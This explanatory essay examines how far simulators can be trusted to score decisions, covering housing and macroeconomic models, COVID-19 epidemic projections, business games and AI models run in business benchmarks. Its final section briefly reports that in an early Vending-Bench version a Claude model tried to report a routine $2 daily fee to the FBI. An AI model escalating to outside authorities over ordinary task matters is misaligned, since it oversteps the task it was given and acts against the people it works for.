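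Baptista and colleagues built two versions of their housing model, one in which investors cared only about rent and one in which they cared only about capital gains. With investors at 4% of households, roughly the current share, the difference between the versions was not very significant. With investors at 16%, the standard deviation of price growth was 1.7 in the rent version and 2.6 in the capital-gains version. Data from today's market could therefore do little to show which version is right, although their predictions would differ sharply for a policy that encouraged many more people to become landlords. The standard model's even split between the two kinds of investor is an assumption.

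All of this holds even if nobody changes their behaviour when the policy changes. A further problem, the Lucas critique, is that even a modeller who knew the right values of $a$ and $b$ for the past could not be sure they would hold under the new tax.

### Plausibility, patterns and fit

The easiest way to test a simulator is to show its behaviour to experts and ask whether it looks reasonable. Baptista and colleagues did something similar by changing one input at a time. Raising every household's income by 10% reduced debt burdens by 10%, and raising the bank's lending target by about 30% raised mortgage approvals by 30%. Both effects go in the direction economists would expect. Such checks are good at catching programming mistakes, but a model can get every direction right and still get the sizes badly wrong. Experts may also approve of a model because its behaviour matches their mistaken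 beliefs.

A somewhat better test is whether the model reproduces well-known statistical patterns, which economists call stylised facts. Examples are the boom-and-bust cycle in house prices and the presence of a few huge firms alongside many tiny ones. In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) think this test is weak because agent-based models have so many adjustable parameters that a modeller can make them produce almost any pattern.

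The test is more convincing when the modellers did not aim to reproduce the pattern. In the housing model, a 1% increase in credit growth goes with an increase of about 0.13% in house price growth, although no rule links the two directly. A study of the United States found an increase of 0.2%. Baptista and colleagues warn that the two figures are not directly comparable, but a simulated link ten times too strong, or in the opposite direction, would have suggested a problem with the model.

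Fitting past data is a more demanding test because the model has to match actual numbers. The housing model's simulated indicators mostly match the historical ones, but the team had tuned some of the model's parameters to those indicators, so the match partly measures how well the tuning worked.

### Forecasts of later data

A modeller can avoid this problem by calibrating the model with data up to some date and then forecasting what came next. The Bank of England's housing model cannot be tested this way because it represents the market's long-run behaviour rather than any particular year. That is common for housing models. *The impact of social influence in Australian real-estate* (2020) presents an agent-based model built to forecast prices beyond the available data, and contrasts this aim with the traditional one of explaining known prices.

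Poledna and colleagues took the test with a model of the whole Austrian economy. It has millions of agents and 64 industries, and its starting point reproduces the state of the economy in a chosen quarter, including total output and the size of each industry. Firms and households forecast growth and inflation with a simple rule, which predicts each from its own latest value, and they re-estimate that rule as new figures arrive. The team ran the model forward many times from each starting quarter and measured the error as

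$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(\hat{y}_t - y_t)^2}$$

where $\hat{y}_t$ is the forecast, $y_t$ is what happened and $n$ is the number of forecasts. Squaring the errors means that one large miss counts for more than several small ones.

They compared the results with those of two standard kinds of model. A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts each economic series from the recent past of all of them. A dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model, a kind many central banks rely on, derives the economy's path from the decisions of households and firms that plan as well as possible for an uncertain future. They compared forecasts of GDP, inflation, household consumption and investment with the DSGE model's. In another exercise, the team took the future paths of imports, exports and government consumption as given and forecast the rest.

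Overall, the agent-based model could compete with both rival models, and Poledna and colleagues believe it was the first to do so. They caution that the DSGE model was a standard version that other researchers could improve, for example with a better account of banks and financial crises. According to Borsos and colleagues, an extended version for the euro area generally forecast the 2007–2008 financial crisis, the European debt crisis and the COVID-19 recession significantly better than standard models did. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) adds housing markets, among other features, to the Austrian design.

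The Bank of Canada has a model from the same family, called CANVAS. Hommes, He and colleagues (*CANVAS*, 2024) report that its forecasts of later data are also competitive with those of a VAR and a DSGE model. CANVAS gives households different incomes and lets firms set prices by rules of thumb, which the Bank's researchers based on laboratory and survey evidence. They used the model to separate the effects of demand, expectations and rising costs on inflation after the pandemic. In its summary of the working paper (*CANVAS*, 2022), the Bank describes the model as a complement to its two main forecasting models.

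Borsos and colleagues say the Bank of Canada was the first central bank to give agent-based models a formal place in its modelling strategy. The Bank classifies them as "specialty models", which are for accounts of the economy too complicated for the main model. This role suits a model like CANVAS, which policymakers can use to see how a decision might turn out if the main model is wrong about how firms set prices.

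Lucas's warning that good forecasts are weak evidence about new policies also applies to the agent-based models. A vector autoregression (VAR) forecasts about as well as they do, even though it contains no households or firms and, in its basic form, does not explain why the series move together.

### Three predictions of real policy changes

The strongest test of a model is to predict the effect of a policy before seeing any data from it. A weaker test compares the model with evidence about past policy changes. Borsos and colleagues describe one by Paul De Grauwe and Eddie Gerba, whose model of imperfectly rational behaviour came closer than a DSGE model to the measured effects of monetary policy shocks. The best-known predictions of a new policy's effects used other types of economic model, and the results varied widely.

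The first concerns BART, the rail system that opened in the San Francisco Bay Area in 1972. Daniel McFadden and his colleagues surveyed commuters before it was available and estimated how they chose between driving alone, sharing a car and taking the bus. In their model, the probability that a commuter picks option $j$ is

$$P_j = \frac{e^{v_j}}{\sum_k e^{v_k}}$$

where $v_j$ is the appeal of the option, calculated from its cost, travel time, waiting time and so on. Once they knew how much people disliked each of these, they could calculate the appeal of a train that nobody had yet taken. McFadden (2001) gives the outcome in *Economic Choices*, his Nobel lecture. The official forecast was that BART would carry 15% of commuters. His group predicted 6.3%, and the real share was 6.2%. He added that they had been lucky to come so close, given the margin of error.

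The second test used PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in the late 1990s and paid poor rural families if their children attended school. The government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to get the payments first, and the other 186 had to wait. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, estimated a model of how parents decide about having children and sending them to school, without using any data from families already receiving the money.

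They could do this because the wages children give up by going to school differed from place to place. The model could therefore capture how schooling responds to this lost income, and Todd and Wolpin treated the subsidy as a reduction in the loss. The model's predicted effects on attendance tracked those measured in the experiment. It predicted that the subsidy would raise completed schooling by about half a year on average. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to score a different design, which moved money from the early grades, where nearly all children attended anyway, to later ones. In the model, that design produced more schooling at a similar cost.

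The third test went badly. Before the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in 1994, economists used models of whole economies to predict its effects on trade. In *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models of the Impact of NAFTA*, Kehoe (2005) examined three of the most prominent models. For one of them, by Drusilla Brown, Alan Deardorff and Robert Stern, he compared the predicted percentage changes in trade relative to GDP with the actual changes between 1988 and 1999.

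| Trade relative to GDP | Predicted change (%) | Actual change (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican exports | 50.8 | 240.6 |
| Mexican imports | 34.0 | 50.5 |
| Canadian exports | 4.3 | 52.9 |
| Canadian imports | 4.2 | 57.7 |
| US exports | 2.9 | 19.1 |
| US imports | 2.3 | 29.9 |

Some of the gap comes from other events in those years, such as the collapse of the Mexican peso at the end of 1994, which made Mexican exports cheaper. The peso's collapse does not easily explain the Canadian figures, though, and Kehoe found that the models also did poorly at predicting which industries would be affected most.

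He traced much of the failure to goods that the three countries had hardly traded before. Trade in these goods grew enormously, but the models mostly scaled up existing trade, so even a large percentage increase left their predictions for these goods close to zero. Economists usually calibrate this kind of model to reproduce the figures for a chosen base year exactly. The models therefore fit past data about as well as they could, but that fit did not reveal the problem.

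### Why a success does not carry over to other policies

General equilibrium models did better in an earlier test. In *An Evaluation of the Performance of an Applied General Equilibrium Model of the Spanish Economy*, Kehoe, Polo and Sancho (1995) examined one model's predictions about the tax reform that accompanied Spain's entry into the European Community in 1986. Once they allowed for other events of the time, the model did well at predicting which prices and industries would rise or fall relative to others. This result was a poor guide to the accuracy of the NAFTA predictions, because the Spanish test was largely about how a tax change affects prices in existing industries, while the effect of NAFTA depended on firms starting to export new products.

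A model can even forecast a total accurately while getting its parts wrong. Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (2003) describes an error in the BART forecast that the overall figure hides. McFadden's group originally treated walking to a BART station as a separate option, and the model overestimated how many people would do this by a factor of twelve. The main reason was that walking to a BART station, in the neighbourhoods where the stations stood, was a different experience from walking to a bus stop. The model could have been used to score advice on whether the railway would attract 15% of commuters, but it would have scored advice on how many parking spaces to build at the stations very badly.

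A successful test mainly supports a model's predictions about policies that work through the behaviour tested. The PROGRESA result supports Todd and Wolpin's account of how parents weigh lost income against schooling, so it lends some credibility to their redesigned subsidy, which works through the same decision. It gives much less support to predictions about hiring better teachers, because the test did not depend on how parents respond to school quality. A programme's size can also matter. If a subsidy kept children in school across a whole country, employers might have to pay the remaining child workers more, and the higher wages would draw some pupils back out of school. An experiment in a few hundred villages would probably miss most of this effect.

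The obvious test of the Bank of England's housing model would be the real limit of October 2014. Researchers would have to adapt the model to represent the market just before that date, predict the limit's effects, and compare them with an estimate from real data. They could make that estimate by looking at whether prices slowed more in places where many people had been borrowing over 4.5 times their income. A good result would be a reason to trust the model on similar limits, but not much reason to trust it on a house-building programme, since the model adds homes only to keep their number at 82% of the number of households.

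## Epidemic models as scorers of COVID-19 measures

When the British government had to choose its COVID-19 measures within days in March 2020, epidemiologists could not check their models against decades of past data, as a central bank can with a housing model. Researchers have since re-run the models with better numbers, compared their output with events, and argued about the results of both exercises.

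### From contacts to deaths

An epidemic model links a measure to deaths through the reproduction number $R$, the average number of people whom each infected person infects. In the simplest version,

$$R = c \times p \times D \times s$$

where $c$ is contacts per day, $p$ the chance of passing on the virus at each contact, $D$ the number of days a person is infectious and $s$ the share of the population that can still catch the disease. At the start of an epidemic $s$ is 1, and $R$ is then called $R_0$. With 12 contacts a day, a 4% chance of transmission and five infectious days, $R_0$ is 2.4.

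Infections rise when $R$ is above 1 and fall when it is below 1. The invented example below starts with 1,000 infected people and follows ten further rounds of infection, which take about two months. It ignores immunity and assumes that 0.9% of infected people die.

| Cut in contacts | $R$ | Infections in tenth round | Infections in all ten rounds | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.44 | 38,300 | 122,000 | 1,100 |
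| 50% | 1.20 | 6,200 | 31,000 | 280 |
| 60% | 0.96 | 660 | 8,000 | 72 |

Only the 60% cut brings $R$ below 1. If a modeller assumes a 60% cut but people manage only 50%, the model underestimates deaths by a factor of about four.

### Report 9

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) set out Imperial College London's projections on 16 March 2020. The projections came from an agent-based model of pandemic influenza that the team had adapted and later released as CovidSim. Its simulated people live in households, go to school or work, and meet others in the community, in numbers that match census and other data. The team based its $R_0$ of 2.4 on the epidemic's early growth in Wuhan. In the model, 44 of every 1,000 infected people go to hospital, 13 of those 44 go to critical care, and nine of the 1,000 die.

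Each measure changes the number of contacts people have. Of those with symptoms, 70% stay at home for a week and cut their outside contacts by 75%. Half of households comply when told to quarantine, and contacts inside the home double. Three quarters of over-70s follow advice to keep their distance. School closures remove contacts at school but raise contacts at home by 50% for students' families, and contacts in the community by 25%. Ferguson and colleagues describe these assumptions as plausible and mostly pessimistic.

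They compared mitigation, which slows the epidemic but lets it run its course, with suppression, which pushes $R$ below 1 to keep infections low until a vaccine arrives. These are some of their projections for Great Britain.

| Measures | Deaths | Peak critical care beds needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Case isolation and household quarantine for three months | 349,000 | 85,000 |
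| The same, plus distancing by over-70s | 258,000 | 61,000 |
| The same, plus distancing by over-70s and school closures | 363,000 | 57,000 |
| Case isolation, quarantine, distancing by everyone and school closures, with the last two switched on and off over two years | 13,000 | 1,800 |

Britain could provide at most about 5,000 critical care beds, and the model estimated that even the best mitigation option would need far more. Ferguson and colleagues concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy. On hospital capacity, this conclusion did not require an accurate model, because mitigation would still have exceeded the limit if the bed estimate had been several times too high. But the team left economic and social harms out of the comparison, and in the suppression run above, distancing was in force 77% of the time.

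How long a measure lasts can matter as much as what it is. With case isolation, household quarantine and distancing by everyone, there were 443,000 simulated deaths when the government applied the measures once, for three months, and 87,000 when it reimposed distancing each time critical care cases rose. Advice to "introduce social distancing" therefore can't have a single score unless the adviser specifies how long distancing should last.

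### When an extra measure adds deaths

In the table, school closures raise deaths from 258,000 to 363,000, although they reduce contacts. Rice, Wynne and colleagues re-ran the model using the released code and got the same pattern (*Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, 2020).

Without school closures, there is a single wave. Most infections are among younger people, who rarely die, and many of them become immune while over-70s are keeping their distance. With closures, the first wave is much smaller, so more younger people can still catch the virus when schools reopen, and a second peak follows among them. Over-70s then stop distancing while many people are still infectious, and the third peak is the deadliest. Rice and colleagues also tested whether children sent home were simply infecting their relatives. Setting the infection rate at home extremely high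 made little difference.

An adviser who recommended adding school closures would therefore score well on peak hospital demand and badly on total deaths. Rice and colleagues argue that nobody can choose the best strategy without deciding whether cases, hospital demand or deaths matter most.

The result also depends on the model having no vaccine. A three-month closure would probably have delayed the later peaks only until the autumn, before vaccines were available. Repeated measures through the winter could have delayed some infections until people had been vaccinated, which would have prevented deaths. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre worried that people would take the finding on closures out of context and apply it to universities during the second wave, then under way.

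### How much the inputs matter

Ferguson and colleagues tested values of $R_0$ from 2.0 to 2.6 and found that the relative effectiveness of the measures barely changed. Rice and colleagues later found that the model fits Britain's recorded deaths best with an $R_0$ between 3.0 and 3.5, above the range tested. They do not count this as a failure of the model, since the information wasn't available in early March.

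$R_0$ is one of many uncertain numbers in CovidSim, which has 940 inputs. Researchers later varied the 19 most influential inputs and ran each of two suppression scenarios 3,000 times. Report 9 had projected 8,700 deaths in the stricter scenario. The new runs averaged almost twice that, and a few gave five or six times as many. Three inputs accounted for about half the variation: the delay between catching the virus and becoming infectious, how much distancing reduces contacts, and how quickly people with symptoms isolate.

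Even these wide ranges did not cover Britain's actual deaths well, partly because the epidemic had started earlier than the model assumed. That is a serious error in the level of deaths, but it is weaker evidence about how well the model ranked the measures, because the researchers did not test how often a change in inputs would make a different measure rank first.

### Projections that change behaviour

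Report 9 projected 510,000 deaths in an epidemic with no control measures and no voluntary caution, which Ferguson and colleagues called unlikely in the same sentence. The government imposed a lockdown a week after they published the report. The Irish Times' *UK Covid inquiry* (2025) puts UK deaths linked to COVID-19 at 230,000 by November 2025. That is less than half the projected number, but it does not show that the projection was too high, because the projection assumed no such measures.

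Comparing an epidemic model's projections with actual deaths can make an accurate model look wrong if its projections prompted measures that saved lives. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 100,000 people will die if a government does nothing. The government acts, and 20,000 die, so the model appears to be wrong by a factor of five. If a worse model had predicted only 20,000 deaths without any measures, the government might have done nothing, and 100,000 people would have died.

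A fairer test is to put the measures that governments actually took into the model and compare its output with what happened. Rice and colleagues did this for the first wave, but they picked the $R_0$ that fitted best, so the good match is closer to calibration than to a held-out test.

Voluntary caution is harder to deal with. People who see hospitals filling up tend to stay at home whatever the rules are. A model that leaves this out will overestimate deaths most under weak measures, where people have the most room to become more cautious, so it will exaggerate the benefit of strict measures over weak ones. This is the Lucas critique applied to an epidemic, and it is one reason some researchers now try to simulate people's reactions with language models.

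### The Omicron scenarios

By December 2021, England had vaccinated most adults and brought in a limited set of rules called Plan B, which included working from home and wearing masks. The government's modelling advisers published scenarios for the new Omicron variant in which deaths peaked at 600 to 6,000 a day if ministers added no further measures. England added none, and daily deaths stayed well below 600.

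The government did what these scenarios described, which seems to make them a cleaner test than Report 9. However, most runs assumed that Omicron was as severe as Delta, the variant before it, and Omicron turned out to be milder. Many people also cut back on socialising before Christmas without being ordered to. Graham Medley, who chaired the advisory group, said at the time that the scenarios were not predictions, and that decision-makers mostly wanted to see situations in which they would have to decide something.

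Medley's explanation of what scenarios are for is reasonable, but scoring advice against a set of scenarios without a mild variant favours advisers who recommend restrictions. If a variant is half as deadly as assumed, further restrictions save half as many lives and may no longer be worth imposing.

### Separating wrong assumptions from model error

When a scenario misses, either its assumptions were wrong or the model was. Let $S(a)$ be the projection under assumptions $a$, $a^*$ the conditions that actually occurred and $y$ the outcome. Then

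$$S(a) - y = [S(a) - S(a^*)] + [S(a^*) - y]$$

The first bracket is the error from wrong assumptions, and the second is the model's own error. Measuring them exactly requires re-running the model with the true conditions.

Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, made an approximate evaluation of the models, using only the scenarios closest to what happened and leaving out the weeks after an unexpected variant took over. The hub had asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths under the same four scenarios, and combined their projections. It released 14 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022.

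Scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant made them outdated, which happened in half the rounds. The hub cancelled another round before release because Omicron arrived so suddenly.

The models made large errors too. A 95% interval should contain the outcome 95% of the time. For weekly deaths, the combined projection's intervals did so 78% of the time, and the typical single model's did so 42% of the time. This is a strong argument for using several models, though the combination was still overconfident. The combined projection also correctly identified only 24% of the periods when cases, admissions or deaths were rising, which is when a government most needs warning.

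The Delta wave shows why the separation is useful. The scenarios included a realistic range for how easily Delta spread, yet the projections were the worst of any period. Howerton and colleagues suggest several causes, including vaccine protection that faded faster than expected and changes in behaviour after a quiet early summer. In 18 of 42 comparisons, the most realistic scenarios did not give the most accurate projections, so some projections were accurate despite less realistic assumptions.

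All these tests concern the level of cases, admissions and deaths. Howerton and colleagues note that decisions about an intervention depend on the difference between scenarios with and without it, which they did not assess. The hub's projections nevertheless informed the US decision to recommend updated boosters for a wide age range from September 2022. Outbreak modellers have also compared how different teams rank the same measures, which tests agreement between models rather than accuracy.

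### Estimating lives saved after the event

Retrospective models start from recorded deaths and work backwards. In 2020 Seth Flaxman and colleagues, many of them at Imperial College, published a model of this kind in *Nature*. It covered 11 European countries up to early May. In simplified form, it sets

$$R_t = R_0 \exp\left(-\sum_k \alpha_k I_{k,t}\right)$$

where $I_{k,t}$ is 1 if measure $k$ is in force on day $t$ and 0 if not, and $\alpha_k$ is the strength of that measure. The researchers chose the strengths that best explained the deaths. They then ran the epidemic again without any measures and took the difference in deaths as the number of lives saved, which came to about 3.1 million. Nearly all the measurable effect came from lockdowns.

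$R_t$ can fall in this model only when a government introduces a measure, so the estimated effect of the measures includes the effect of any caution that people would have shown anyway. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that people would have changed their behaviour without orders, so that the no-measures run overestimates deaths.

Kristian Soltesz and colleagues replied in the same journal with a different objection. They ran simulations with the original code and concluded that the measures together had clearly reduced the spread of the virus, but that the data could not reliably show how much each one contributed. Most countries introduced several measures within a couple of weeks. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, with a delay that varies from person to person, so death counts don't clearly separate the effects of measures that started a few days apart. Sweden complicates the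 lockdown result because transmission fell there without a lockdown, so the model had to attribute the fall to measures that it estimated to have almost no effect elsewhere.

This is the same problem as in the housing example, where the data fixed only the sum of two unknown parameters. A government could use the model as evidence that acting was better than doing nothing. But if one adviser had recommended a lockdown and another a ban on public events, the model would be a poor way to choose between them.

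### The Covid Inquiry's 23,000 deaths

In November 2025, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, used a model to judge the timing of the first lockdown. Its *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* estimates that England would have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July 2020 if the lockdown of 23 March had begun a week earlier. The figure comes from an estimated 48% reduction, based on evidence from Neil Ferguson and a paper by Knock and colleagues. BBC News reported in *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* that, according to the inquiry, the delay had "led to 23,000 more deaths".

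Critics objected quickly. In GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson argue that the inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) calls the 48% figure "simply not credible", because a meta-analysis found that lockdowns reduced COVID-19 deaths by just over 3% on average.

A reduction of about half is conceivable. In the simplest model, taking every measure a week earlier divides later infections by the factor by which they would have grown in that week. If infections double every seven days, that halves them. Rice and colleagues suggest that cases in early March may have been doubling every three days or so, in which case acting a week earlier would cut later infections by about 80%. The meta-analysis estimates the average effect of a lockdown, which differs from the effect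 of acting earlier in a fast-growing epidemic.

The 3% figure would matter more if the compulsory lockdown had been the only measure moved earlier. On 16 March, a week before the lockdown, the government had already asked people to isolate, quarantine and keep their distance. If that advice and people's own caution caused most of the fall in transmission, making the rules compulsory a week earlier would have had less effect.

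The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, wrote to the inquiry about this in February 2026. It had confirmed with Ferguson that the modelled counterfactual started both the voluntary measures and the lockdown a week earlier, whereas the inquiry's executive summary had attributed the whole reduction to the lockdown. The regulator also objected to the summary's claim that modelling had "established" the number, but it did not question the inquiry's conclusions about timing.

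In his reply, *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the inquiry's secretary accepted that "established" was "too definitive". He said that the paper by Knock and colleagues had not made the role of the voluntary measures clear, and that the correction did not change the inquiry's position, which rested on all the evidence it had heard. That may be a fair defence of the view that Britain acted too late, but it does not support 23,000 as an estimate of what an earlier lockdown alone would have achieved, because nobody ran that counterfactual to produce the figure.

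The estimate also stops on 1 July 2020. A smaller first wave would have left more people without immunity that autumn, so some of those 23,000 people might have died in the second wave, while others would have lived long enough to be vaccinated. Estimating the lives an earlier start would have saved over the whole pandemic requires further assumptions about what the government and the public would have done that winter.

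## Business simulators and real managerial performance

A company that raises its prices can't observe what its profit would have been at the old ones, but a business game can calculate profit at both prices. Teachers have used such games since the 1950s. Psychologists use them to measure how well people handle complicated decisions, and AI researchers now do the same with language models. Because a game scores the player as well as the decision, researchers can test it in a way they can't test epidemic models, by following good and bad players into their careers and seeing who does better.

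### How a game turns decisions into profit

In most games a round stands for a month or a quarter. Once every company has made its decisions for the round, the game works out how many units customers buy. Designers rarely publish the equations for this step, but in 1983 Gold and Pray published a model that many others have since built on. It sets the size of the whole market as

$$Q = g_1\,P^{-(g_2+g_3P)}\,M^{(g_4-g_5M)}\,R^{(g_6-g_7R)}$$

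where $P$ is the average price, $M$ is average spending on marketing and $R$ is average spending on research and development. The designer chooses the values of $g_1$ to $g_7$. Each company then gets a share of the market that depends on how its own price and spending compare with its rivals'. Marketing enters as a running average over several rounds, so an advertising campaign still brings in some customers after it ends.

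A company's profit for the round is the number of units it sells multiplied by its margin per unit, minus its other costs. After the last round, the game ranks companies on a measure such as total profit or return on investment.

Suppose two companies share a market of 10,000 units. Each unit costs $12 to make, and each company has $25,000 of other costs. Company $i$'s share of the market is

$$\frac{p_i^{-a}}{p_1^{-a}+p_2^{-a}}$$

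where $p_i$ is its price and a larger $a$ means that customers switch more readily to the cheaper product. The first company is thinking of cutting its price from $20 to $18.

| Prices | First company's profit if $a$ = 3 | First company's profit if $a$ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $20 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Only the first cuts to $18 | $9,700 | $16,900 |
| Both cut to $18 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

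An adviser who recommended the cut would score well only if $a$ were 8 and the rival kept its price at $20. The designer chose $a$ and another player chose the rival's price, so the score depends on their choices as well as on the quality of the advice.

The parameter values a designer chooses can produce absurd demand. Goosen (2010), in *Is the Gold/Pray Simulation Demand Model Valid and Is It Really Robust*, tested the Gold and Pray equation with their published numbers, using the marketing values for research too. At a price of $50, raising advertising from $100 to $1,000 increased demand from 1,675 units to about 12.6 million. If the exponent on $M$ is instead $0.5 - 0.0001M$, the same increase raises demand by only 66%. With that exponent, demand peaks at about $670 of advertising and falls beyond that, and Goosen doubts that real customers behave this way.

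He argues more broadly that putting advertising into a demand equation builds a theory of advertising into the game, and that theory may be wrong. This matters a great deal if someone uses the game to decide whether a real company should advertise more. It matters less in a classroom, because students can learn to read accounts and plan ahead even if the simulated customers behave unrealistically.

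### Student players five years later

Early studies that checked business games against real life compared groups of players. Some found that successful executives also tended to do well in the games. These group comparisons could not show whether a student's result predicted that student's own career.

Norris and Snyder (1981), in *External Validation*, sent questionnaires to 100 business graduates who had played a management game five years earlier, and 54 replied. The game grade, which depended mainly on return on investment, had no significant relationship with promotions, percentage pay rises or the number of levels between the graduate and the chief executive.

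Two years later, a better-designed study found a link. In *A Longitudinal Study of the External Validity of a Business Management Game* (Wolfe and Roberts, 1983), 142 final-year students each ran a company alone for ten weekly rounds, competing against seven others. Students in the earlier study had played in teams, so a weak player could share a strong team's result. Five years later, 82 of the 142 students supplied information about their careers.

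Students who had placed higher in the game earned more, with a correlation between game rank and salary of 0.24 to 0.28, depending on the measure of game success. They were also slightly more satisfied with their jobs. The links with promotions and percentage pay rises were weaker and not statistically significant.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Even if the true correlation were 0.25, a study of 54 people would fail to detect it slightly more than half the time at the usual significance threshold. With 82 people, a measured correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true value from about 0.03 to 0.44. The details of the second study are also uncertain. *Peer Group Indicators of the External Validity of Business Games* (Wolfe and Roberts, 1992), describing the journal version of that study, reports significant links with pay rises and promotions that the 1983 report had not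 found.

A correlation of 0.25 is also not much use for choosing between two people. If game scores and salaries both follow a bell curve, the chance that the better player of a random pair also has the higher salary is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

where $r$ is the correlation. For 0.25 this comes to 58%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin.

The career measures also have problems. People in large organisations tend to be further from the chief executive however good they are, and Norris and Snyder found that they also reported fewer promotions. Salaries vary by industry and city, and are hard to measure by questionnaire. When Wolfe and Roberts later asked graduates to recall the previous year's salary, the answers correlated only 0.66 with what the same people had reported at the time. Few people run anything five years after graduating, so a game about running a whole company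 may test skills that most of the graduates had not yet had a chance to use.

The 1992 study followed another 142 graduates, who had played in teams of four or five. This time the predictor was teammates' rankings of each other on qualities such as leadership and influence on decisions. The average ranking correlated 0.32 with promotions and 0.22 with income. This is useful evidence about teammates' judgement, but it doesn't show whether the game's score predicts career success, because a student could impress teammates while their simulated company lost money.

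### The Tailorshop

German psychologists have used a simulated shirt factory called the Tailorshop for decades. Players run it for 12 simulated months and directly control 12 of its 24 variables, including the number of workers and the advertising budget. Their task is to make the company as valuable as they can, but they don't know how the variables affect one another.

Danner, Hagemann and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Performance in Dynamic Decision Making*, gave the game to 158 employees of companies around Heidelberg and asked their supervisors to rate their performance at work. The researchers scored the game in two ways, by the total change in the company's value and by the number of months in which the value rose.

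| Game score | Correlation with supervisor ratings | Correlation with income | Correlation with an intelligence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change in value | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Months in which value rose | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

Danner and colleagues recommend the second score, partly because its link with supervisor ratings was statistically significant and the first score's was not. But 0.15 and 0.19 are very close, and with 158 people the difference could easily be chance. More worryingly, the two scores correlated only 0.13 with each other, so they would often rank two players differently, even though both come from the same 12 months of the same game. Anyone who scores advisers with a business game has to make the same choice between scores, and final profit, the obvious one, was if anything the slightly worse predictor here.

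The sample also says little about managers. Only 6% of the participants were managers or senior officials, while 40% worked in services or sales.

### The overlap with general intelligence

Clever people may do well both in games and at work, in which case a short intelligence test could replace the game. In *Beyond IQ*, Danner, Hagemann and colleagues (2011) gave 173 employees two intelligence tests and had them play the Tailorshop and a space-flight game. They used the two games to estimate a general ability to make decisions in changing situations. This ability correlated 0.86 with general intelligence, and once they took intelligence into account, it added nothing to predictions of income, social status and education.

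It did help to predict supervisor ratings (correlation 0.25). Intelligence had almost no relationship with the ratings (0.03), although many other studies have found one. Danner and colleagues suggest that this is because supervisors in different occupations judge people by different standards. The participants' average age and mix of occupations match those in the other Heidelberg study, so the two papers probably describe largely the same people and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

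Other studies offer some support. The same paper cites a study by Martin Kersting of 73 police officers, whose performance in a similar task correlated 0.37 with supervisor ratings, or 0.29 after controlling for intelligence. *The Incremental Contribution of Complex Problem Solving Skills* (2019) reports that scores on complex problem-solving tests help predict salary and job complexity, but not seniority, even after accounting for intelligence and education.

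Part of the reason for the low correlations is that a single game is a noisy measurement. If $r_{true}$ is the correlation that perfect measurements would give, the observed one is

$$r_{obs} = r_{true}\sqrt{\rho_x\,\rho_y}$$

where $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning the share of the variation in each that isn't random error. *Beyond IQ* puts the Tailorshop's reliability at 0.52 on the first occasion and that of the supervisor ratings at 0.95. An observed correlation of 0.19 would then correspond to a true one of about 0.27. Letting each person play many times would bring the observed figure closer to that, but 0.27 is still low.

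The evidence suggests that business games predict success at work weakly, and that much of what they measure is general intelligence. Even a strong correlation would not show that a game scores decisions correctly, because someone who reasons well will tend to learn the rules quickly and also do well at work, whether or not the game's customers resemble real ones. So a good game score may be mild evidence of a person's ability without being evidence that the prices they charged in the game would work in a real shop.

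The correlations between simulator scores and managerial performance in humans may not hold for AI systems, because they depend on abilities that tend to go together in people. An AI system might be excellent at working out demand equations but poor at noticing that a customer is lying to it.

### GPT-4o as chief executive of a car maker

In 2024 a group including three academics from Cambridge Judge Business School compared people with OpenAI's GPT-4o in a game about the US car industry. According to the school, the game used real data on car sales and past prices, and 344 people took part between February and July. The players were students from Central and South Asian universities and senior executives at a South Asian bank. One of the researchers, Hamza Mudassir, founded the company that designed the game.

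heise's *AI as boss* explains that players had more than 500,000 possible combinations of decisions in each round. They had to maximise the company's market value and keep their job for as long as possible, because a virtual board could dismiss them for missing its targets. GPT-4o outperformed most of the humans on measures such as profit and market share. But it pursued short-term growth so hard that it coped badly with a sudden market shock, and the board dismissed it sooner than the best students.

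GPT-4o is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of what current models can do. The disagreement between the two scores is of more lasting interest. A company would choose GPT-4o over a student if it judged them by profit, but would choose the student if it judged them by survival.

The board also dismissed the executives sooner than the students. If the game measured managerial ability well, the executives' years of senior experience should have given them an advantage. They were bankers running a car maker, so that experience may not have helped much. Alternatively, the game may reward something other than good management.

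### Vending-Bench 2

The best-known business simulator for current AI systems is Vending-Bench 2, from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI models. An AI model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. It starts with $500, finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee for the machine's location. Some suppliers try to cheat it, some deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. Equations determine how much each product sells each day.

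The score is the money in the account at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Each run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models process), according to TechFeed. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in continuing to make sensible decisions throughout the year. In an early version of the test, for example, a Claude model tried to report the $2 daily fee to the FBI.

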